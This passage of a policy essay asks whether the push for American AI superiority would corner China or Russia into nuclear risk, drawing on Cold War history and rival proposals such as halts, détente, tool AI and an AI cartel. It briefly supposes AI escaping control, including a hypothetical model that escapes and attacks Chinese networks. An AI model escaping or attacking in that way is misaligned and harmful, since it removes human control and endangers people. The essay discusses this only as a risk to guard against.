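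The monopoly also tempted some Americans to attack before it ended. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in a 1950 interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, had just said in a speech that America should be willing to accept even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". In 1947 a board reviewing the atomic tests at Bikini wanted the government to redefine aggression so that the president could strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff passed the proposal to Truman as a political decision for him, without arguing against it. Gentile concludes that preventive war had serious supporters but never became official policy.

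Truman's advisers argued against a surprise attack on the Soviet Union in *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council paper of April 1950. They thought an attack would be "morally corrosive" and repugnant to many Americans. They also thought it would fail, because the Kremlin wouldn't surrender and could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. A rival worried about an American lead in AI might find some reassurance in the moral objection, but the military one would no longer apply if the lead were decisive. The 1950 debate doesn't show whether the moral objection alone would have prevented an attack. The debate also fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to stop someone else from getting one.

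NSC 68 is an early version of the strategy that Aschenbrenner and Amodei now propose. It called for the West to build up its strength until the Kremlin had to adapt, and then to sign agreements that recorded the Soviet retreat. Until then, it said, any offer of a general settlement "could be only a tactic" for winning public support and reducing the risk of war during the build-up. It also said that real control of atomic energy required opening up Soviet society, and that the Soviet system couldn't survive this in its existing form. If Beijing received Amodei's terms today, it could reasonably suspect similar thinking behind them.

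Even Britain, America's closest ally, found American atomic promises unreliable. Britain had pooled its research with America's under the Quebec Agreement, which is Aschenbrenner's model for his inner coalition. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing. Most of its members had never heard of the agreement. Britain gave up its right to a say in whether America used the bomb in 1948, and tested its own bomb in 1952.

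### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After America lost its nuclear monopoly, Eisenhower tried to share the benefits of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Under Atoms for Peace, which he announced in December 1953, America would help other countries use nuclear energy if they accepted safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them. In return, the five that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to share civilian technology and work towards disarmament.

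In 1963 Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, though American protection of countries such as West Germany and Japan probably mattered as much. But sharing nuclear technology also helped some countries build bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined the treaty, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sharing AI in return for restraint would probably be riskier, because a government can secretly copy a model, unlike a reactor.

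Both Aschenbrenner and Amodei cite this bargain, but none of the existing nuclear powers had to give up its arsenal to join it. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, which protected its position. China denounced it as a superpower monopoly and joined only in 1992, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. The treaty is therefore good evidence that strong states can agree to restrain weaker ones. Aschenbrenner's deal would ask China to act as Sweden and Japan did when they agreed to forgo nuclear weapons they were capable of building.

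Some states that did give something up have regretted it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory, which it probably couldn't have fired, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2022. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons.

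### The Soviet collapse

The Soviet collapse, which Amodei invokes with the phrase "eternal 1991", is the best evidence for his strategy. The Soviet Union had a huge nuclear arsenal, but it lost a long economic and technological competition without attacking anyone to avoid defeat. Its leaders also agreed to large arms reductions as the country declined.

However, Soviet leaders had no reason to think anyone was about to disarm them. The Soviet Union still had around 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1991. They could lose Eastern Europe, and eventually the Soviet Union itself, without exposing Moscow to conquest. Western governments were also asking for much less than Aschenbrenner would. They offered loans, arms treaties and diplomatic respect, and didn't require the Soviet Union to abandon its most important military technology.

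The peaceful outcome also depended on who led the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Eastern Europe in 1989 and mostly kept them in their barracks, a few months after China's leaders had sent the army against protesters in Beijing. Other Soviet officials would have chosen differently. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed civilians in Lithuania, and in August hardliners held Gorbachev prisoner for three days and cut him off from the system for authorising nuclear strikes. Xi Jinping seems unlikely to regard Gorbachev as a model. Soon after taking power, he reportedly told Chinese officials that the Soviet Union fell because nobody was man enough to resist.

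The advantage that democracies held in 1991 did not last either. Russia recovered enough to invade its neighbours, and Vladimir Putin has called the Soviet collapse a geopolitical catastrophe. Amodei could answer that the democracies should have kept a bigger lead, but Russia's nuclear weapons would have limited how they could use it.

### Star Wars and the war scare of 1983

Some people credit the Soviet retreat to American technology, particularly the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983 and critics called Star Wars. They argue that Soviet leaders realised they couldn't keep up and so made concessions. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Pavel Podvig checked this account against the papers of a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry.

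Soviet leaders did see the shield as an attempt to stop them from retaliating after an American first strike. In July 1985 they approved a large programme to develop their own missile defences and space weapons. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, they offered deep cuts in their nuclear forces but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit the shield. Two days later, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat it. Engineers proposed faster-burning rockets, gliding warheads, and a heavy missile with eight separate second stages that would present the defences with many targets early in its flight. A Soviet scientific commission had already concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

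In 1987 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American missile shield, and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Podvig argues that plans for countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate, and that the shield had mainly hindered agreement. If he is right, they made their biggest concessions after they had stopped worrying about their deterrent, which weakens the case that fear of American technology produces deals. But the Soviets had years to find an answer to a shield that was still mostly a plan, and an AI breakthrough might leave a rival much less time.

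Soviet leaders had also worried about losing without a war. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his East German counterpart that the Americans wanted superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found the remark in East German files. China's leaders might see Aschenbrenner's offer the same way.

Historians disagree about how close NATO and the Soviet Union came to war in November 1983, when NATO's Able Archer exercise practised the release of nuclear weapons. The case for real danger relies heavily on documents collected by the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington. According to the Archive (2025), American intelligence reported that a Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, an American general, later asked what might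 have happened if the United States had raised its own alert in response. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded from more than 75 interviews that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The State Department has since deleted Perroots's account from its official history.

Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth. The KGB's computerised project for detecting a surprise attack, which features in many accounts of the scare, was still at the research stage. Its experts didn't settle on its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand and had a spy at NATO headquarters. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. Four days after the exercise ended, the Politburo met and discussed only domestic business.

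Both accounts could be partly right, since some air units might have gone on alert while the Politburo paid little attention. But even Miles's account is only limited reassurance about AI. Soviet officials stayed calm largely because they could see what NATO was doing, and according to the Modern War Institute article, each side would be unlikely to see the other's progress towards superintelligence as clearly.

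### Japan's decision for war

Japan in 1941 is the clearest case of a state that attacked because it expected to get weaker. In July Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. The freeze stopped Japan from buying American oil, which made up about 80 per cent of its supply. Historians still argue about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off all the oil or officials applied the freeze more strictly than he intended. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to give up much of what it had conquered in China.

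The Japanese navy had enough oil for two years at most. It also expected its strength to fall from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's in late 1941 to around 30 per cent by 1944. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without a dangerous operation. Few of Japan's leaders thought they could win a long war. They hoped the Americans would settle if Japan quickly seized enough territory.

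Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 shows the danger of using economic pressure to make a rival give in, because the oil embargo gave Japan a deadline. Anthropic's picture of a closing window in AI could have a similar effect. But defeat in 1941 did not have to mean the immediate destruction of Japan's cities, whereas a Chinese leader who attacked the United States today would have to expect China's cities to be destroyed immediately. Chip controls also differ from the embargo because ships stop when they run out of oil, while a data centre keeps running on the chips it has, and China makes more of its own chips every year.

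China has lived under American chip controls since October 2022 and has so far responded with smuggling, stockpiling, heavy investment and export controls on minerals that American industry needs. It hasn't gone to war over them. That could change if its leaders came to believe that the chips would decide their survival, but China's four years of restraint should count for more than an analogy with 1941.

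### Plans to attack China's nuclear programme

In the early 1960s the United States was the nuclear power watching a rival, China, catch up. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending in covert paramilitary teams, according to the National Security Archive (2001). *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes an April 1963 study in which the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack. They admitted that even force came with "no guarantee". Kennedy's national security adviser tried to interest the Soviet ambassador in joint action against China, but the ambassador wouldn't discuss it. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month.

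A raid might not have worked. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and were surprised that it used uranium. In 1962 the CIA hadn't yet worked out that a plant at Lanzhou was meant to enrich uranium and would soon be ready to start. A planner looking at AI today could easily find large data centres but would struggle to tell what was happening inside them.

The State Department official Robert Johnson also persuaded people that America could live with a Chinese bomb. He argued that China might not behave as recklessly as some feared and that America would keep its nuclear superiority. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the line "present policies require no change" from the department's study. Johnson was mostly right. His argument worked because a few Chinese bombs didn't threaten America's ability to retaliate,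 and it would be much harder to make about a rival's superintelligence.

Five years later, after border fighting with China in March 1969, Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites. China had only a handful of crude weapons, which it could hardly count on to survive a first strike, so it was closer to being a cornered rival than any other state in these examples. China agreed to negotiate, which CNA, an American research organisation, calls a rare success for nuclear threats.

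The success was limited and dangerous. Mao Zedong and his deputy Lin Biao began to suspect that the talks were a "smokescreen" for a sneak attack. They left Beijing, and in October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). The talks produced no final settlement for more than a decade. Little is known about what Moscow planned, and the threats may have been a bluff. China also improved its relations with the United States, which gave it a way out that did not depend on Soviet terms.

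Of these cases, 1969 most directly supports bargaining from strength against a weak nuclear power. But the Soviets wanted only talks, which required China to give up very little, and the Chinese still came close to treating the offer as part of an attack. A demand that China stop developing superintelligence would require it to give up far more.

### Why the Gulf War says so little

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the coalition could bomb Baghdad for weeks without risking a nuclear attack on London or New York. The coalition's technology was decisive against the Iraqi army, but a nuclear-armed state that loses nine-tenths of its missiles can still destroy its enemy's cities.

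The part of the 1991 Gulf War most relevant to nuclear deterrence went badly for the coalition. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from launchers on trucks, and coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting them over open desert with almost complete control of the sky. The US Air Force's official survey couldn't confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Inspectors later found a much larger nuclear programme than the coalition had known about when it chose its targets. American sensors are far better now, but the war is a weak precedent for disarming China.

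The Gulf War also offers little support for bargaining from strength. Saddam Hussein had more than five months to leave Kuwait, but he did not withdraw, despite a United Nations deadline and half a million American troops gathering to his south.

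## Do the critics' alternatives handle a threatened nuclear rival better?

Critics of Aschenbrenner and Amodei have a strong case that racing for superiority is dangerous. But their own plans also depend on how China and Russia behave, and few explain what should happen if either country refuses to cooperate.

### The suicide race

Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, published *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay. He thinks the race to AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

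Tegmark wants governments to press ahead instead with *tool AI*, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals, such as finding new medicines or driving cars safely. Companies could release only systems that met national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft. For AGI, he wants a numerical guarantee that people could control it, comparable to regulators' expectation that a jet engine fail less than once in a million hours. The rules would also apply during development, because AGI could escape before release. No company can offer such a guarantee, so work on AGI would in effect stop.

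Tegmark's plan starts with domestic bans rather than a treaty. He expects the United States and China each to ban uncontrollable AGI for their own sake, since neither the White House nor the Chinese Communist Party wants to lose power to a machine. The two countries would then align their standards and press everyone else to adopt them. China wouldn't have to trust the United States at the beginning, as long as it shared Tegmark's view of the danger.

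Tegmark says almost nothing about nuclear weapons. In a reply to a reader, he supposes that countries with tool AI would remain in today's state of mutually assured destruction, with no incentive to conquer each other. This doesn't follow from his definition of the term. He counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders want to keep control of it. Programs that pick out missile launchers in satellite images or guide interceptors are controllable and have specific goals, so they fit the definition too. Enough progress on such tools could threaten China's deterrent without anyone building AGI. Tegmark supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, so he might accept limits on these tools as well, but governments would have to negotiate and verify them.

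Tegmark's plan also has a problem with Russia. He imagines the United States and China "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world", and mentions countries with weak or corrupt governments. That might work on most countries, but Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads. It has little advanced AI to shut down now, but if it acquired some, perhaps by theft, the other two powers could not safely force it to stop.

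### What if China races anyway?

Several readers asked Tegmark what the United States should do if Chinese leaders don't share his fears. One pointed out that racing can make sense for the United States even if a loss of control is likely, as long as China will race regardless.

Some invented numbers illustrate the point. Let an American victory with the AI under control be worth 100 to the United States, a Chinese victory 20, a world in which nobody races 60, and a loss of control 0. If both countries race, assume that America gets there first but that the chance of losing control is 80 per cent. If China races alone, it can be more careful, and the chance is 50 per cent. Racing is then worth 20 on average to the United States, and leaving the field to China is worth 10. If *c* is the chance that China would race alone, holding back is worth

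10*c* + 60(1 − *c*),

which is better than racing as long as *c* is below 80 per cent.

Suppose the race has a one in four chance of causing a nuclear war, which is also worth 0. Racing is then worth only 15, and holding back is better until *c* reaches 90 per cent. So the danger of a threatened rival strengthens Tegmark's case, though he doesn't make this argument.

In reply to readers, Tegmark repeated that restraint is in each country's own interest. One reader objected that leaders may accept some risk of losing control of AGI if the alternative is the other side taking over. A government could also enforce safety standards on commercial products while secretly developing AGI for its armed forces. If so, self-interest isn't enough. Either the two countries need a way to check on each other, or everyone must already believe that AGI is uncontrollable, which is the point in dispute. Another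 reader noted that a government might want a dangerous AI in a sealed laboratory to learn what its enemies could do with one, so warning it about the danger could make it race harder.

Other readers were more afraid of permanent authoritarian rule than of humans losing control of AI. One guessed that Amodei would put the chance of such rule at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acted to prevent it, well above his estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI. Another pointed out that the two camps may agree on how likely dictatorship is if humans keep control of AI, and differ only on how likely humans are to keep it. Suppose both put the chance of a permanent dictatorship under human control at 80 per cent. Someone who thinks humans have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control will then put the overall risk of dictatorship at 72 per cent, while someone who gives them only a 20 per cent chance will put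 it at 16 per cent and worry much more about losing control.

Tegmark replied that even people who mainly fear dictatorship have no reason to build something nobody can control. That is a fair answer about AGI, but it doesn't address the fear of dictatorship. A dictator would want AI that can be controlled, such as surveillance and censorship software, and under Tegmark's plan the Chinese Communist Party could keep developing it at full speed.

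### Would superiority bring dominance?

Other critics, who draw on the study of international relations, doubt that superintelligence would let the United States set the rules for everyone else. Most wars are limited, and in them political will often matters more than technology. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, yet the Taliban returned to power in 2021. In the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival, it withdrew from Somalia and couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

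These critics also doubt that a lead would last. It might last if there were a sharp break between very capable AI and superintelligence, but otherwise a rival slightly behind could still do a great deal and might catch up. Leadership also depends on trade, alliances and institutions that other countries accept. If America damaged these while pursuing AI dominance, it might have only military threats left to enforce its safety rules.

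The critics would rather treat particular uses of AI as security threats than all AI progress. The United States could keep some chip controls while working with China on safety, and both countries could slowly build norms against the most dangerous uses, modeled on the taboo against using nuclear weapons. American officials seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Korea in 1953 but apparently not against Iraq in 1991, though scholars disagree about how much of this change the taboo explains.

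This is a good argument against expecting an "eternal 1991", but it would do less to reassure a government that fears for its survival. In 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months, though the United States then failed to build a lasting government in their place. Chinese leaders would hardly feel safer knowing that Americans might struggle to run China after overthrowing them. The critics themselves accept that superintelligence might cripple nuclear deterrence, and that there may be too little time for new norms to take hold.

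Failure of the critics' plan would at least be less dangerous than failure of a bid for dominance. If China ignored the norms, the United States would still have its allies, its chip controls and its nuclear weapons. China would have no deadline for using force, because nobody would be trying to put it in a hopeless position.

### A halt, a détente and a cartel

MIRI wants an international halt to the development of frontier AI, possibly for decades. It admits in its May 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, that the political will for this doesn't exist. It therefore asks governments to start by building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide if they later decide to. Governments could use it for anything from a pause of a few months to a long moratorium.

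A halt has a clear attraction for Beijing because MIRI's proposed treaty would put the same obligations on every member. Aschenbrenner's deal would leave the United States with superintelligence and China without it, whereas under a halt neither would have it.

MIRI rates the risk of war as low under a halt and high under both an American national project and a system of threatened sabotage. These ratings are its own judgement, and the low one seems to assume that the important countries have joined the halt. MIRI wants members to enforce the halt collectively. Sanctions might be enough against a small country that refused, but enforcement against China or Russia could mean threatening a nuclear power over its AI programme, which is also what makes the other plans dangerous.

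A halt on AI development wouldn't necessarily stop military research that uses existing AI. American companies would still have better models and more chips than their Chinese competitors, and engineers could spend ten years using those models and chips to improve sensors and interceptors. MIRI concedes that a halt is "not a complete strategy". To protect China's deterrent, a halt would need to come with limits on the equipment needed for a disarming strike.

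In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, pays much closer attention to what a frightened China might do. He thinks Xi could reasonably suspect that the United States will act before China finishes its military build-up. He compares the period after Anthropic announced Mythos, when America had such a model and China did not, to the American atomic monopoly of the late 1940s. But he sees much less self-restraint in Washington now than under Truman.

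Ferguson thinks China's most obvious pre-emptive move would be to take political control of Taiwan's chip industry, possibly without an invasion or a blockade. China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to stop it. He believes such a crisis is much closer than most experts assume, because the risk of an American cyberattack grows the longer China waits.

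He recommends an arms control agreement that covers AI, and a joint American and Chinese regime to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading. He says the Soviets wouldn't discuss limits until they had caught up, but that China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The Soviet example seems to weaken this argument, because the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in the late 1940s and chose to catch up first, as China might.

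The proposed regime would also have had to form very quickly. Ferguson notes that Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, and that OpenAI may already have done so by June. Russia would be worse off than under the last such arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it helped to write. Ferguson's regime would rest on the two countries that lead in AI, and Russia would be one of those that had to do without.

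Ferguson's call for American self-restraint is more promising. The United States could stop talking about dominance and limit its most threatening weapons without waiting for China to sign an agreement. But he doesn't specify which programmes it should give up, or what it should do if China takes advantage of that restraint.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, reject the popular proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments let inspectors into nuclear power stations partly because a visit reveals little about their tanks and aircraft, but AI inspections could reveal much more. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose the cartel that would make military AI easy to recognise.

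Long-range missiles show how this might work. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Later the armed forces moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while the space agencies kept launching large liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Nobody made these choices for the sake of arms control, but an AI cartel would deliberately make military systems distinguishable, for example by requiring them to carry digital watermarks or run on isolated networks. Companies might join to protect their sales. American chemical firms supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

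Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that the cartel is possible only if being first to AGI doesn't give one state a massive pre-emptive advantage over its adversaries. They think this condition will hold because they expect the United States and China to reach each milestone at about the same time. The cartel could make an ordinary rivalry safer if they are right, but if they are wrong, the temptation to cheat would be too great and the cartel would break down in the situation that worries Aschenbrenner.

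### Could anyone verify restraint?

Supporters of superiority reply that secretly breaking an agreement would be too tempting, that nobody has shown how to verify one, and that autocracies would carry on regardless. Amodei has partly moved away from this position by supporting an attempt at a joint pause.

The most developed idea for verification is to account for computing power, as Brundage proposes. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to make and use a lot of electricity. But even MIRI, one of the strongest advocates of a halt, lists basic parts of the problem among its roughly 400 open research questions. These include which chips governments would need to monitor during a halt and how they could tell what known chips are being used for.

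Inspectors might account for nearly all of a country's advanced chips and still miss too many. If a country had 10 million chips and inspectors could account for 98 per cent of them, the other 200,000 would be enough for a serious secret project. Inspectors would have to account for 99.9 per cent to bring that number down to 10,000.

Enforcing a halt would also get harder over time. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed for a dangerous model by two thirds each year, a project that needs 200,000 chips today would need about 2,500 in four years. One of Tegmark's readers expected such a project to be possible in a small private data centre within about ten years, and eventually on a home computer. Governments would then have to confiscate powerful computers and inspect one another's secret military sites, which the reader thought they would never do. This is a serious objection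 to a halt lasting decades, but a weaker one to a pause of a few years, during which each side could make its nuclear forces harder to destroy.

Governments are a long way from agreeing to anything like this. In March 2026 the White House described its national strategy as achieving "global AI dominance" and asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI, according to Ferguson. In June Trump signed an order that only asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

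Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". It uses that term only because Trump dislikes the term AI, which doesn't mean the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

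The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*, 2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump said he would leave American regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). By mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

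The channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But the channel is designed for incidents, and it wouldn't ease Beijing's main fear, because an American laboratory could come within months of a decisive advantage without any incident to report.

Russia isn't part of the arrangement, and its recent offers have concerned the New START limits rather than AI. Moscow could use the dialogue on nuclear risks promised in Shenzhen to raise AI's effect on its deterrent, if the talks take place.

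The superiority camp has reason to doubt that China would stop. China gives up little by publicly supporting human control, and its commerce ministry quickly dismissed Amodei's call to slow down. But judging by the record of 2026, autocracies are not the only obstacle to restraint. The United States has made dominance its official goal and has not offered to stop either.

### A suspected secret project

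Under an agreed halt, the United States or China could still become a cornered rival if it suspected the other of cheating. Suppose Chinese intelligence found signs of a hidden American AI project. Beijing would have the same fears as in an open race, but its own programme would have stopped.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period in which governments don't know what their rivals' AI can do. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. Racing governments have little reason to be transparent, but her argument counts against a long halt with poor inspections, which would prolong the uncertainty.

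Good inspections could reduce it considerably. Suppose Chinese officials start with a 5 per cent suspicion that the United States is cheating. Their spies would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if there were a secret project, and 10 per cent of the time if there weren't. After an alarm, the chance that the project is real would be

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1),

or about 30 per cent. The alarm is probably false, but that is still a frightening number. Now suppose the treaty lets inspectors visit at short notice, and that they would find a real project nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, slightly below where it started.

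Governments don't always respond to evidence this calmly. United Nations inspectors spent nearly four months in Iraq in 2002 and 2003 without finding stockpiles of banned weapons, and the United States invaded anyway. But Iraq couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, so American leaders risked far less by invading than Chinese leaders would by attacking the United States.

The treaty banning biological weapons, which MIRI cites as a precedent, is more encouraging in one way. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Western governments suspected this, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they didn't attack. One likely reason is that the Soviet programme didn't endanger Western nuclear forces. An AI treaty would be more likely to survive suspicions of cheating if both sides were similarly confident that their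 submarines, mobile launchers and command networks were safe.

It would also help if the honest side could restart its own programme quickly. If a cheat needs 18 months to turn a hidden project into a decisive weapon, and the other side discovers it after six, that leaves a year to respond. Scrapping data centres under the treaty would slow both the cheat and the response, so a stricter treaty isn't obviously safer.

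China would become a cornered rival if Aschenbrenner's plan succeeded, whereas under a halt this would happen if somebody cheated or appeared to. This difference is the main advantage of restraint over superiority, but a halt needs the consent of both governments, while either can race alone.

| Approach | What the rival supposedly wants | What reassures it | How the approach fails |
|---|---|---|---|
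| Aschenbrenner's lead and late offer | To survive on tolerable terms | A promise not to interfere | The rival doesn't believe the promise and acts while it can |
| Amodei's entente | A share of AI's benefits, and no war with a stronger coalition | The coalition's treatment of earlier members | The regime sees the democratic terms as a threat to its rule |
| MAIM | Not to fall far behind | Its own ability to sabotage the leader | Sabotage doesn't work, or it escalates |
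| Tool AI | To keep control of its own AI | The other side's equal interest in avoiding AGI | One side thinks it can control AGI, or military tools threaten the deterrent |
| Norms and narrower controls | Safety and status without a war | American restraint | AI advances faster than the norms |
| International halt | Neither to lose the race nor to lose control of AI | Equal rules and inspections | A nuclear power stays out or appears to cheat |
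| American–Chinese détente | Protection from an American first move | American self-restraint and arms control | China prefers to catch up first, or Russia resists |
| AI cartel | Predictable competition and an edge over outsiders | Military AI that it can recognise | Somebody gains a decisive lead |
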